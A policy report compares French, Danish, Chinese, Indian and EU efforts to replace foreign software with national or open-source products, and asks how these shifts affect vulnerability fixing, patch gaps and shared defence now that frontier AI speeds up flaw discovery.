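# Digital sovereignty and AI-driven cyberattacks: does national software improve security or weaken collective defence?

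## What digital sovereignty means for software, and how flaws are found and fixed

Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to control the technology it depends on, including software. Outside the United States, much of that software is foreign. A European ministry typically writes its letters in Microsoft Word, keeps them on Microsoft's servers and runs its computers on Microsoft Windows. A growing number of governments want to replace such products with software made or controlled at home, a policy known as national substitution. They have political and economic reasons, and they also expect to be safer, though it is harder to establish whether they would be. Every large program contains errors that attackers can use, called vulnerabilities or flaws. Engineers in many countries work together to find and fix them, sharing their discoveries and repairs. In this report, "collective defence"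 means this cooperation, not a military alliance. When a ministry changes its software, it also changes how it takes part in that cooperation.

On 22 October 2026 the Cour des comptes, which audits the French state's spending, told ministries to start leaving Microsoft's office tools in 2027 and to finish within three to four years. According to Le Monde Informatique's *La Cour des comptes veut accélérer la sortie de Microsoft* (2026), the state spent about €100 million on office and collaboration tools in 2025, up 50% in five years. Licences, most of them Microsoft's, accounted for €61 million of this. The court estimates that an open-source suite on a cloud with the French state's security certification would cost about €100 per workstation a year, against €250 for Microsoft 365. The state would also have to pay to retrain staff and adapt in-house applications that rely on Microsoft features.

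DINUM, the French state's digital directorate, is also replacing its operating system. It announced in the press release *Souveraineté numérique* (8 April 2026) that it would move its own computers from Windows to Linux, an open-source alternative. Every ministry had to write a plan by the autumn to reduce its dependence on non-European suppliers, from antivirus programs to network equipment.

When a ministry considers leaving Microsoft, its head of IT can estimate the licence fees more easily than the security work. Microsoft employs thousands of security staff and sends fixes to customers on a fixed day each month. Leaving ends the ministry's dependence on a company subject to American law, but someone else must then find and fix flaws in the replacement and install the fixes on the ministry's machines. The move can also end up smaller than planned. Denmark's digital ministry announced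 in June 2025 that all its staff would be off Microsoft Office by that autumn. Six months later, the project was a pilot of 38 people and many of the ministry's computers still ran Windows, according to *Danemark*, an elegartech blog post that draws on the Danish trade press.

### Four arrangements under one name

*Redefining Digital Sovereignty* (Chung, 2026) defines a state as digitally sovereign when it can make and enforce rules for the digital systems it relies on, which takes technical knowledge as well as legal power. Others use the term more loosely, and *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (Ruohonen, Stark and colleagues, 2026) calls the concept "regrettably vague". *Searching for European Alternatives* (Sarkar, 2026) notes that China's doctrine of cyber sovereignty, set out in 2010, includes control over online content. It also examines 22 cases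 from 2005 to 2025 in which European public bodies decided to leave a dominant product. The reasons they gave were mostly cost or lock-in (the expense of leaving a supplier) before 2020, and mostly sovereignty afterwards. Sarkar chose the cases by hand, so they are evidence that governments' stated reasons have changed, but they don't show how many governments switch.

Digital sovereignty in software can mean any of four arrangements, which differ a good deal in who can fix a flaw.

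A country can write its own code from scratch. The state or a domestic firm then knows the code and can change any of it, and no foreign supplier can withdraw it. But hardly anyone abroad runs the program, so few people there have a reason to look for its flaws.

Far more often, a country builds a national version of open-source code, which anyone may read, copy and alter. Programmers call the original project upstream and the products and versions built from it downstream. A downstream team can stay close to the original, adding its own settings and taking in each new release, or it can make a fork, a separately maintained copy that develops independently. LibreOffice, the office suite that appears most often in Sarkar's list, began in 2010 as a fork of OpenOffice. The owners of a fork decide everything about it, but they must watch the original project for fixes and carry over each one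 that still applies.

A government can also keep the foreign product and have a local company run it. Bleu, a project of the French firms Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's software on a cloud in France under French security rules. According to Le Monde Informatique, the Cour des comptes considers this insufficient because the supplier is still an American company subject to American law and the ministry still depends on it. When someone finds a flaw in Word, Microsoft writes the fix and the local operator can only install it.

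Data localisation requires even less. Organisations must store or process data inside a territory, but the requirement doesn't cover the code. It may not even keep foreign authorities from accessing the data. Ruohonen and colleagues explain that one country's law can apply to a data centre in another, and their standard example is the US CLOUD Act. They think it is more useful to ask who can administer a service, access it and restore it after a failure.

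The European Commission has turned some of these distinctions into a scale for buying cloud services, described in PA Consulting's *Cases på digital suverænitet* (2026), a catalogue for the Danish authorities. At level 0, a company outside the EU has exclusive control and only foreign law applies. At level 1, EU law applies on paper, with little practical enforcement. At level 2, the EU can enforce its law, but the service still depends heavily on outsiders. At level 3, outsiders have only marginal control, and at level 4, the EU controls both the technology and its operation, with no critical dependency elsewhere. The Commission asked for at least level 2 in a €180 million tender announced in autumn 2025. The scale ranks only control, so a service at level 4 can still have unpatched flaws.

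The national label is also a poor guide to where the code came from, since practically all software depends on other software. The French directorate's Linux system, Sécurix, is a version of NixOS, an international Linux project, with adjustments from the French cybersecurity agency, according to *Souveraineté numérique* (yinqi, 2026), published on a French open-source community site. DAWO (2026), the Dutch government's "digitally autonomous government work environment" project, also builds its desktop on NixOS. Dutch municipalities are testing it with MijnBureau, a collaboration suite that contains French components, according to NL Digital Government. A flaw in a NixOS package could therefore affect both desktops at once, although each government presents its own as sovereign.

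Sarkar calls open source and digital sovereignty "uneasy bedfellows" because open-source projects accept work from anywhere and have no central authority for a government to command. In *Souveraineté numérique*, CIANUM, France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, describes absolute sovereignty as an illusory ambition and calls for organised cooperation instead.

### One flaw, from the first mistake to the last update

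How much this matters for security depends on what happens to a flaw after someone introduces it. Heartbleed, one of the best-documented flaws in shared software, went through every stage of that process.

At the end of 2011 a developer contributed a new feature to OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts web traffic. The code lacked one check, and the maintainer who reviewed it missed the omission. OpenSSL released the flawed code in March 2012, and Linux distributions, web servers and network equipment adopted it. The flaw, later named Heartbleed, let anyone on the internet read fragments of a vulnerable server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. For two years it was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. The people who find a zero-day may work for the vendor, a university, an intelligence service or a criminal gang, and they can report it,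 sell it or use it.

In spring 2014, Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, and a team at the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other. Mehta privately told the OpenSSL maintainers on 1 April, and Codenomicon reported it to Finland's national cybersecurity centre. Both were practising coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer about a flaw in confidence and publishes it after a fix exists or a deadline passes. The deadline, often 90 days, exists because some vendors would otherwise leave flaws unfixed for years.

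OpenSSL's maintainers published a repaired version on 7 April. The flaw also received the number CVE-2014-0160 under Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the shared international numbering system for publicly known flaws. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, launched CVE in 1999 and has run it with US government money. Several hundred companies, open-source projects and public agencies around the world can issue numbers. Each record briefly describes the flaw and lists the versions affected. Much of the work of finding and fixing flaws depends on this shared numbering. It lets one company's scanner look for a flaw that another company's engineer reported, and it lets a hospital in Lyon tell which flaw a warning from the Japanese authorities refers to.

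Downstream projects then had to adopt the fix. The large Linux distributions rebuilt their packages within a day or so. Manufacturers that had built OpenSSL into routers or firewalls took longer, and some customers did not know their devices contained it. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components, is meant to let customers check. Finally, the administrator of each machine had to install the update.

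Once the fix was public, Heartbleed became an N-day, a known vulnerability that has a fix but remains open on machines without the update. The time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on users' machines is called the patch gap. It is dangerous because attackers can find the mistake by studying the fix. The Canada Revenue Agency took its online services down on 8 April, one day after the fix was released. By then someone had used Heartbleed to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers.

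The length of the patch gap depends partly on how many parties must pass a fix along, and a national version adds more of them. The developers of DAWO, the Dutch desktop, lock the exact versions of everything they take from NixOS, so an upstream fix reaches them only when they choose to move to newer versions. They did so on 6 November 2026, and at the same time dropped a design application because it relied on an outdated version of Electron, a toolkit on which many desktop programs run. According to the notes to DAWO's *Release 0.1.0*, a workplace can add its own layer of settings to the common core, and its computers then check that layer for updates at regular intervals. A fix may thus pass from the component's author to NixOS, then to DAWO, through the workplace's layer and finally to the laptop. If all these steps run automatically and often, the delay may be small. If one of them needs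 an official who is away, every later step is delayed too.

National teams can also send fixes and improvements back to the original project. Austria's armed forces, which replaced Microsoft Office with LibreOffice, put more than five person-years of development into features they needed, and every LibreOffice user now has them, according to It's FOSS's *Austria's Armed Forces Gets Rid of Microsoft Office (Mostly) for LibreOffice*. Teams can contribute security fixes the same way. If a national team keeps a fix to itself, users of the original software stay exposed, and the team has to fit the fix into every new version.

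### What frontier AI changed in 2026

For most of the history of computing, the supply of skilled labour limited how many software flaws were found and exploited. An expert could take weeks to find a serious flaw, and as long again to write an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw. Few people could do either. Attackers therefore concentrated on products with hundreds of millions of users, where the rewards were greatest, and many obscure programs were left alone because no skilled person had examined them. In 2026 the most capable general AI models, known as frontier AI, could do in hours work that had taken a specialist weeks. The turning point for many governments was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April and that found and exploited flaws at scale.

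AI models that search code for flaws have helped both defenders and attackers. A maintainer can have a model search the code before release, and a ministry can examine a product that it could never have afforded to audit by hand. An attacker can run the same kind of search, or start from a published fix and have a working exploit before most users have installed the update. People still do most of the slow work, which is checking reports, writing repairs that break nothing else, and getting them onto every machine. An open-source project with two volunteers may receive more valid reports in a month than it used to see in a year. Who will do this work, and how quickly, now matters a great deal to a government choosing its software, but people who agree on these facts still give it different advice.

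Supporters of replacing foreign software with national products argue that a state can protect only software whose code and suppliers it controls. Supporters of collective defence respond that flaws are found and fixed fastest in code that the whole world uses and repairs together, and that national versions cut their users off from that work. A third group would keep the shared open-source code, but build, check and update it under national control and send every fix back to the shared project.

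## What China, India and the EU have done to replace foreign software

China, India and the European Union all want to depend less on foreign software, most of it American, and by 2026 each had a programme under way. The programmes differ in how much they make compulsory and in what replaces the foreign products, and both differences affect security. When a government orders a whole sector to switch by a fixed date, many machines change software even if the replacement is not ready. If it only gives domestic bidders an advantage, its staff may have to run and update both foreign and domestic products for years.

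### China

China calls its programme Xinchuang, a contraction of the Chinese for "information technology application innovation". The aim is for the armed forces, government offices and state-owned companies to run on Chinese chips, operating systems and other software. Officials carry it out through purchasing rules, instructions to state companies and notices, some of them unpublished.

The purchasing rules are the most visible part of China's effort. In December 2023 the government issued guidelines for agencies above the township, the lowest level of Chinese administration. These agencies must prioritise processors and operating systems that the state considers "safe and reliable", according to the technology news site Verdict, which drew on a Financial Times report. The industry ministry published lists of approved chips, operating systems and centralised databases, all from Chinese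 companies. Approvals last three years, so those on the first lists lapse at the end of December 2026 unless the authorities renew them. Some foreign technology may still be allowed. The lists show who makes each product and that the state has accepted it, but they do not show how quickly the maker fixes flaws.

State-owned companies are subject to a separate 2022 directive, known as Document 79. In *China Intensifies Push to ‘Delete America’ From Its Technology*, Lin (2024) reported for the Wall Street Journal that the directive requires those in finance, energy and other sectors to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027, according to people familiar with it. She also reported that it was so sensitive that senior officials and executives could read it but not make copies. The companies must report their progress every quarter, according to Verdict.

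A public document has that number, but its subject is different. The 2022 *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises*, from SASAC, the commission that supervises state companies, announces a campaign to make those companies more productive by measuring them against the best in the world. SASAC sent it to the companies that belong directly to the central government and to its counterparts in the provinces and larger cities. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University translated the public text and found nothing in it about removing foreign software, although the notice does urge companies to innovate in-house.

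The 2027 deadline therefore rests on the Journal's sources. The public text may be an edited version, which would fit the account that nobody could copy the order, or the companies may have received the software instruction separately. Either way, outsiders can't check which systems the deadline covers or what exceptions it allows. The deadline is probably still binding in practice, because the Communist Party, the central government or SASAC appoints the heads of the central companies, who have good reason to treat an instruction as an order even if no statute backs it.

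In January 2026 the authorities told Chinese companies to stop using cybersecurity software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, according to the Reuters report in Aaj TV's *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026). The firms included VMware, Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet from the United States and Check Point from Israel. Fox Business' *China bans dozen US and Israeli cybersecurity firms over national security concerns* also lists the American firm CrowdStrike. The authorities feared the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. Reuters relied on two or three people with knowledge of the notice and could not establish how many companies had received it, so its legal force and reach are unclear.

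The fear has a technical basis, because security software needs deep access to a computer to watch it for attacks. The same access lets the supplier learn from an attack on one customer and protect the others, often in many countries. A Chinese company that drops a foreign product avoids the risk but also loses this protection, unless its domestic supplier sees as many attacks.

It is hard to measure how much foreign software China has replaced. State companies send quarterly reports to the government, but Beijing does not publish a running count of the machines that have changed. Lin describes the Chinese market closing to American technology companies that had long thrived there, which is good evidence that replacement is under way but poor evidence of how far it has gone. A government agency may also buy an approved Chinese operating system but keep Windows on the computers that run its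 older programs, which a purchasing list would not show.

Much of the technical base of China's replacement software comes from outside China. Kylin, the operating system most closely associated with the programme, began at the National University of Defense Technology. Its first versions used FreeBSD, an open-source system with American roots, and the current ones use Linux. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, developed openEuler, a Linux system for servers. It published the code at the end of 2019 and two years later gave the project to the OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese organisation that looks after open-source software. Other companies, including the maker of Kylin, build their own server products from openEuler. An approved Chinese server may therefore run a company's version of openEuler, which is itself a version of Linux, and a fix for the Linux kernel has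 to pass through openEuler and then the company's version to reach that server.

Huawei's openGauss database derives from version 9.2 of PostgreSQL, an open-source database that developers in many countries maintain. PostgreSQL's developers stopped issuing fixes for that version in 2017, three years before Huawei published openGauss, so the openGauss team has to adapt later PostgreSQL fixes to its older code.

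Of the systems developed in the three jurisdictions, HarmonyOS, also from Huawei, has moved furthest from foreign code. Huawei introduced it in 2019, after American sanctions had cut the company off from Google's version of Android. The early phone versions still contained Android's open-source code so that they could run Android apps. In 2024 Huawei released a version without that code. It has Huawei's own kernel, the core program that gives other programs access to the hardware, and runs only apps written for it. But OpenHarmony, the open-source project HarmonyOS draws on, includes OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained the Heartbleed flaw.

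### India

India favours local content in public procurement but has no general order to remove foreign software. Its main rule is the Public Procurement (Preference to Make in India) Order of 2017, which the government tightened in 2020. It binds central ministries, the bodies they control and state-owned companies, and covers everything from steel to software. The order sorts bidders by local content, the share of a product's value that comes from India. Class I suppliers have at least 50%, and Class II suppliers have between 20% and 50%. Suppliers below 20% can normally bid only when the buyer opens a global tender. If the lowest bid comes from outside Class I, the buyer invites the cheapest Class I supplier within 20% of that price to match it and take the contract.

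This gives an Indian software company a second chance to bid, at a price it did not offer the first time. It doesn't ban any software, so a ministry can still run Windows and Oracle databases. Local content measures where money and work go, not whether anyone in India can repair the code, which matters more to an official dealing with an urgent flaw.

For email, the state went beyond a preference. The Government of India's email policy, which dates from the mid-2010s, requires officials to use only the service of the National Informatics Centre (NIC), the government's own IT agency, for official messages. The policy covers all central government employees and state government employees who use the central service. Exempt organisations must run their own email under the same policy. In 2023 NIC invited bids for a new cloud service, and Zoho, a software company from Chennai, won. Zoho describes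 the tender as competitive and the evaluation as exhaustive. The Wire's *Over 16 lakh govt email accounts moved to Zoho* adds that shortlisted bidders had to demonstrate their systems to groups of government users.

The figures for India's email migration are better than any available for China. TelecomTalk's *Indian Govt Migrates 16.68 Lakh Official Email Accounts to Zoho Platform* reported that the government had moved about 1.27 million accounts by December 2025, of which 745,000 belonged to central government employees. According to Tech Observer's *Govt migrates 16.68 lakh govt email accounts to Zoho for ₹180 crore*, Jitin Prasada, a junior minister for electronics and IT, told the lower house of parliament on 1 April 2026 that the total had reached 1.668 million. The government had spent ₹1.8 billion (roughly $20 million), or about ₹1,080 per account.

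The state pays Zoho ₹170 to ₹300 a month for each account it successfully moves, depending on mailbox size, which ranges from 30 GB to 100 GB. Spending so far equals four to six months' fees for the average account. A full year for all 1.668 million accounts would cost between ₹3.4 billion and ₹6 billion, so the annual bill will be higher than the figure the minister gave to parliament, which is the cost of starting.

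The contract also brought an alternative to Microsoft Office. Storyboard18's *MeitY mandates NIC email system, migrates 12.68 lakh official accounts to Zoho* describes a suite developed in India, with word processing, spreadsheets and presentations. The number of migrated email accounts doesn't show how many officials write documents in the suite, since an official with a Zoho mailbox can still use Word.

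The government says the project complies with the Make in India rules and that the state keeps full ownership of all data and of the intellectual property created under the contract. Those terms cover the messages and anything Zoho writes for the state, but they don't obviously cover Zoho's existing product, which is closed code that only Zoho's engineers can change. When a researcher finds a flaw in it, Indian officials have to wait for Zoho to fix it, much as a French ministry has to wait for Microsoft. The advantage is that Zoho is an Indian company under Indian law, so a foreign government can't easily order it to cut off the service or hand over the mail.

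Critics quoted in The Wire say that the move undermines NIC and implies that the state's own technologists can't build a cloud email service. Official mail was already supposed to stay with NIC, so the move mostly shifted work from a state agency to a private Indian company, which matters when comparing India with Europe. The migration shows that India can move well over a million accounts to a domestic supplier in a few years, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if ministries had to give up a foreign product that their other programs depended on.

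India's attempts to replace Windows are older and smaller. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, a government research organisation, released the first version of BOSS (Bharat Operating System Solutions) in 2007. BOSS adds support for Indian languages to Debian, a Linux system that volunteers around the world maintain. Most government offices stayed with Windows. In 2023 the defence ministry began replacing Windows on its internet-connected computers with a newer system, Maya. Government engineers built Maya from Ubuntu, a Linux system from the British company Canonical. Ubuntu takes most of its packages from Debian, so both Indian systems are based on foreign software and a flaw in a Debian package can affect both. Neither system has a public count of users to compare with the email figures.

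India's electronics ministry still approves foreign cloud providers, including Amazon and Microsoft, alongside Indian companies, on condition that they keep government data in the country. Business Today's *Much of India’s technology stack is built on technologies developed elsewhere* (2026) took up the resulting unease in June, arguing that India runs much of its digital future on a "borrowed stack" and asking whether the country could control the underlying technologies. A stack consists of the layers of technology, from chips through operating systems to applications, that a digital service depends on. The Zoho contract changes the software officials see, but the processors, and in most offices the operating system, are still foreign.

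### The European Union

The EU has less power over its members' government offices than Beijing has over a state company. National and regional governments buy their own software, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose laws, offer money and set conditions on its own purchases. It did all three in the Technological Sovereignty Package of 3 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), the package consists of two draft laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, an Open Source Strategy and a plan for the energy sector. The draft laws will become binding only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt them, and the strategy is non-binding.

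According to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), the EU depends on outsiders for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three American companies hold over 70%. The Commission says that technological sovereignty "does not mean isolation, protectionism, or tech decoupling", and it includes partnerships with trusted countries among the ways to achieve it.

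The draft Cloud and AI Development Act comes closest in the package to ordering public bodies to change suppliers. According to Ruohonen and colleagues, EU institutions and member states would have to assess the risks of the cloud services that public bodies use, including the sensitivity of the data, the likelihood and effects of unlawful access, and how an interruption would affect public order. Where they found undue risk, the public body would have to move to another provider within twelve months. They would also have to consider whether new contrac​ts should go to several suppliers at once. *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a further plan to keep cloud companies that fail the EU's sovereignty criteria out of sensitive uses.

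Ruohonen and colleagues doubt the twelve-month limit, because the big cloud providers are so hard to leave that nobody can yet reliably estimate how long a move takes. They also find the range of risks surprisingly narrow compared with an existing EU cybersecurity directive that covers all hazards. The three mandatory points concern the data, access to it and continuity of service. An assessor could cover all three without asking how quickly a provider finds and fixes flaws.

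The EU relies on persuasion and money to change the software on officials' own computers. In *The EU Open Source Strategy*, the European Commission says it will write guidance for public buyers, support new open-source products, including operating systems, and create an Open Source Maintenance Instrument to maintain critical components. According to the Commission's *Commission boosts open and interoperable digital ecosystems for public administrations* (2026), public buyers have tended to ask for bundles of services with itemised prices, which favours sellers of proprietary products over open-source suppliers. The Commission has now awarded its own cloud tender with sovereignty as the main criterion, and it hopes other buyers will copy the method.

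The EU's technological sovereignty package includes little money for open source. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) puts the amount at €2 billion over seven years and notes that most of the package's larger figures, such as €200 billion for data centres, are targets for investment by others. *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), by the campaign group Free Software Foundation Europe, estimates that the EU spends €264 billion a year on IT, most of it proprietary. The open-source money averages about 0.1% of that each year.

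Supporters of free software have mixed feelings about the strategy. FSFE thinks it could change public purchasing fundamentally, but only with binding rules and long-term funding. The French association April is more critical. Its *Despite its good intentions, the European Commission is missing the opportunity* (2026) argues that the Commission describes the obstacles fairly accurately but refuses to give free software priority in the public sector. A blog post, *For EU Open Source, the Budget Is the Policy* (2026), notes that member states had already asked the Commission to strengthen open-source requirements in EU-funded systems by 2020. That deadline passed, and the new strategy is still non-binding.

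The EU's toughest measure, a revised Cybersecurity Act that the Commission proposed in January 2026, targets a different group of suppliers, those outside the EU that are judged high-risk. Unlike the strategy, it would be directly binding law. According to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), it covers 18 critical sectors and would force mobile networks to remove these suppliers' equipment. Under the procedure described in eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*, the Commission and member states assess the risks together, the Commission designates a supplier as high-risk, and operators then have a set period to phase out its components. An operator that broke the rules could be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package*.

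Member states have been softening the proposal. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reported that they want more flexibility in the 36 months that mobile operators would have to remove risky equipment. The Commission had also wanted the power to designate entire countries as sources of risk, so that a supplier's ties to such a country could count against it. Governments dropped this for fear of economic retaliation from China, according to a Politico report cited on 3 December in Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (2026). The EU would instead look at individual companies and keep the power to ban their equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch MEP, objected that the EU would lose influence if it did not name its adversaries. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity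 resilience and capabilities* (2026) expected adoption in late 2026 or, more likely, 2027.

The argument over the Act has been about Huawei and Chinese network equipment, but the office software that European governments say they want to replace is American. So the EU is addressing its dependence on Chinese equipment with binding rules and its dependence on American software with guidance and subsidies. The draft Act would exclude some foreign suppliers, but it would also fund more collective defence. It would raise the budget of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, by more than 80% and have it run a common service for managing vulnerabilities.

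Actual replacement happens in national and regional offices. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein, on the Danish border, has gone much further than the French or Danish ministries. heise online (2026), a German technology news service, calls its switch probably the most ambitious open-source project in any German state administration. c't's *Schleswig Holstein Wechsel von Microsoft zu Open Source* (2025) sets out what replaces what:

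| Microsoft product | Replacement in Schleswig-Holstein |
|---|---|
| Office | LibreOffice |
| Exchange and Outlook (email) | Open-Xchange and Thunderbird |
| SharePoint (shared files) | Nextcloud |
| Active Directory (user accounts and permissions) | Univention Corporate Server |
| Windows | Linux |

The state started with its office suite. In early 2025 LibreOffice was on all of its nearly 30,000 IT workplaces, but most still had Microsoft Office as well. By the end of that year, almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. The remaining 20% or so depend on specialised administrative programs that need Word or Excel. The state can install LibreOffice quickly, but these workplaces can't switch until each program's maker adapts it or the state finds a replacement.

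The digital ministry expected to save €15 million in licence fees in 2026 against a one-off investment of €9 million. The ministry runs the project, so it has an interest in good figures. Kianusch Stender, an opposition member of the state parliament, disputes what the figures mean and says that far fewer than 80% of employees can work properly with the new programs. Staff were divided in October 2026, when 49% rated the switch positively, according to ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026).

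The switch to a new operating system is far behind. In September 2026 the state chancellery in Kiel, the premier's office, reported that it had largely finished moving from Windows to Linux, which involved just over 200 people (s3nnet, *Lesezeichen · Nachfolger von Windows*). According to Niemeyer (2026), *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig*, the whole plan covers 60,000 computers. That is twice the number of workplaces c't gives, so the two figures are evidently for different things. On either figure, the chancellery is less than 1% of the total.

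Other administrations are following. Swiss IT Magazine's *Mecklenburg-Vorpommern will sich auch von MS Office verabschieden* (2026) reports that neighbouring Mecklenburg-Vorpommern has moved from SharePoint to Nextcloud and now intends to stop using Microsoft Office. Over 50,000 employees there are to work with open-source systems, according to taz's *Digitale Unabhängigkeit* (2026). The Open Source Initiative's *OSI welcomes the European Union’s “Tech Sovereignty” package* reports that the EU institutions are starting to use openDesk and a messaging system built on the open standard Matrix. A company owned by the German government assembles the openDesk suite from existing open-source programs, including Nextcloud, Open-Xchange and an online editor derived from LibreOffice.

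These products come largely from European companies and foundations, though Thunderbird belongs to a subsidiary of the American Mozilla Foundation, and they have users and contributors around the world. Schleswig-Holstein, openDesk and many private companies use the same programs, so they all benefit when a researcher finds a flaw in Nextcloud before an attacker can use it against them. The Indian state, by contrast, depends on Zoho alone to find and repair flaws in Zoho's suite.

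### Order, preference and persuasion

China comes closest to ordering the replacement of foreign software. Its purchasing rules formally set priorities, but the approved lists contain only Chinese products, and state companies reportedly have a deadline to switch. India requires officials to use one email service and otherwise prefers domestic suppliers, while still buying foreign products. In the EU, replacing foreign office software depends mostly on guidance, funding and the decisions of individual administrations. The binding rules now in draft cover cloud services and high-risk equipment.

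Governments that do more to compel the switch from foreign software have not shown more visible results. The most reliable figures come from an Indian contract and a German state, and in both, email and office programs are replaced years before operating systems. Most of the operating systems that replace Windows, including Kylin, openEuler, BOSS, Maya and those on desktops in Kiel, run the Linux kernel, so three governments with very different politics depend on many of the same fixes.

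| | China | India | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measures | Purchasing lists (2023); Document 79 (2022); notice on security software (January 2026) | Make in India order (2017); official email policy; Zoho contract (tender in 2023) | Tech Sovereignty Package (June 2026); revised Cybersecurity Act (proposed January 2026) |
| Legal force | Official purchasing rules; the 2027 deadline and the 2026 notice are known only from press reports | Binding preference in purchasing; compulsory email service | Strategy not binding; draft laws not yet in force |
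| Whom it binds | Agencies above township level; state companies; an unknown number of other firms | Central ministries, the bodies they control and state companies; email users in some state governments | Public bodies and operators in critical sectors, once the laws pass |
| Progress | No public count of machines | 1.668 million email accounts by April 2026 | Schleswig-Holstein: almost 80% of workplaces outside tax on LibreOffice, just over 200 chancellery staff on Linux |
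| Technical base | Linux (Kylin, openEuler), a PostgreSQL fork, Huawei's own HarmonyOS | Zoho's closed suite; Debian and Ubuntu (BOSS, Maya) | LibreOffice, Nextcloud, Open-Xchange, openDesk, Linux |
| Foreign supply | Some exceptions possible | Continues in cloud services and operating systems | Still over 80% of digital products and services |

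## The case for replacing foreign software with national software

In April 2016 China's president, Xi Jinping, told a cybersecurity conference that dependence on other countries for core technology was China's greatest hidden danger. He compared a company that relied on foreign suppliers for vital components to a house built on someone else's foundations, which might not survive a storm however large and handsome it was. Officials elsewhere now make similar arguments. The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026) quotes S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's electronics and IT ministry, as saying in July 2026 that in AI "there is no other option but to build domestic capacity".

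Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview raised the same worry in Brussels. *Und was, wenn sie es abschalten?* (Erenoglu, 2026) reports that 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in early May 2026 that a race against time had begun and Europe was not prepared. Anthropic had given about forty organisations access to the model, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google, but none was European. ENISA obtained access only in June, after weeks of negotiation.

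Not all advocates of national software want to make everything at home. *Technology Sovereignty*, by Rath and Sharma, a former Indian central banker and an independent researcher, defines sovereignty as keeping control of critical choices and being able to keep operating when an outside supplier stops supplying. They care less about where a server is located than about who holds the encryption keys and writes the updates. Their argument supports replacing the software whose loss would do the most damage and buying the rest wherever it is best.

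Supporters of national substitution worry about four threats: denial (losing access to a service), espionage, sabotage (damaging or disabling a system), and criminal attacks, mostly for money. They make five arguments, each addressing only some of these threats.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | A state can't work without its software. A foreign government can order the supplier to withdraw it. | Use software that no foreign government can take away. | Denial |
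| Compelled access | A foreign government can make its companies hand over data or hide a weakness in a product. Customers can't detect this. | Use suppliers that answer only to domestic law. | Espionage, sabotage |
| Maintainers | Whoever maintains widely used code can change it on every machine. Some maintainers live under hostile governments. | Rely on code that trusted people at home maintain. | Sabotage, espionage |
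| Smaller prize | Attackers pick targets that repay the effort of finding a flaw. A flaw in national software opens only one country's machines. | National software attracts fewer attackers. | Criminal attack |
| Own fixes | Attackers use a flaw until someone fixes it. A foreign vendor decides when to write a fix, and for which versions. | A state that owns the code can order fixes sooner. | Criminal attack, and any other attack through a known flaw |

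### When the supplier stops

Nayara Energy owns a refinery in Gujarat with about 8% of India's refining capacity and runs more than 6,750 petrol stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara in a new round of sanctions against Russia over the war in Ukraine. Microsoft suspended its services to the company on 28 July, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* (2025). Staff lost Outlook and Teams, and Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data although it had paid for its licences in full. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reported that it hired Rediff, an Indian provider, for email in the meantime. Nayara also took Microsoft's Indian subsidiary to the Delhi High Court.

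Microsoft restored all of Nayara's services on the Wednesday morning, before the hearing. Its spokesperson confirmed this and said the company was talking to the EU about continuing the service. In Nayara's view, Microsoft had acted on its own reading of European sanctions when neither American nor Indian law required it to. Nayara also announced that the court had disposed of the case in its favour. Thyagarajan, however, reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara withdrew its petition because the services were back, and that the judge left it free to return to court. The court never decided whether Microsoft was entitled to apply a European sanction to an Indian customer.

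The cut-off seems to have done little lasting damage. Nayara's lawyers had told the court of severe disruption, but once the services were back the company reported no disruption to business continuity. Its refinery did reduce output, but according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025), this was because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts. Using Indian email would not have solved either problem. Supporters of substitution are alarmed that an American company, citing a European measure, stopped serving an Indian one, and that the Indian government had no say in it.

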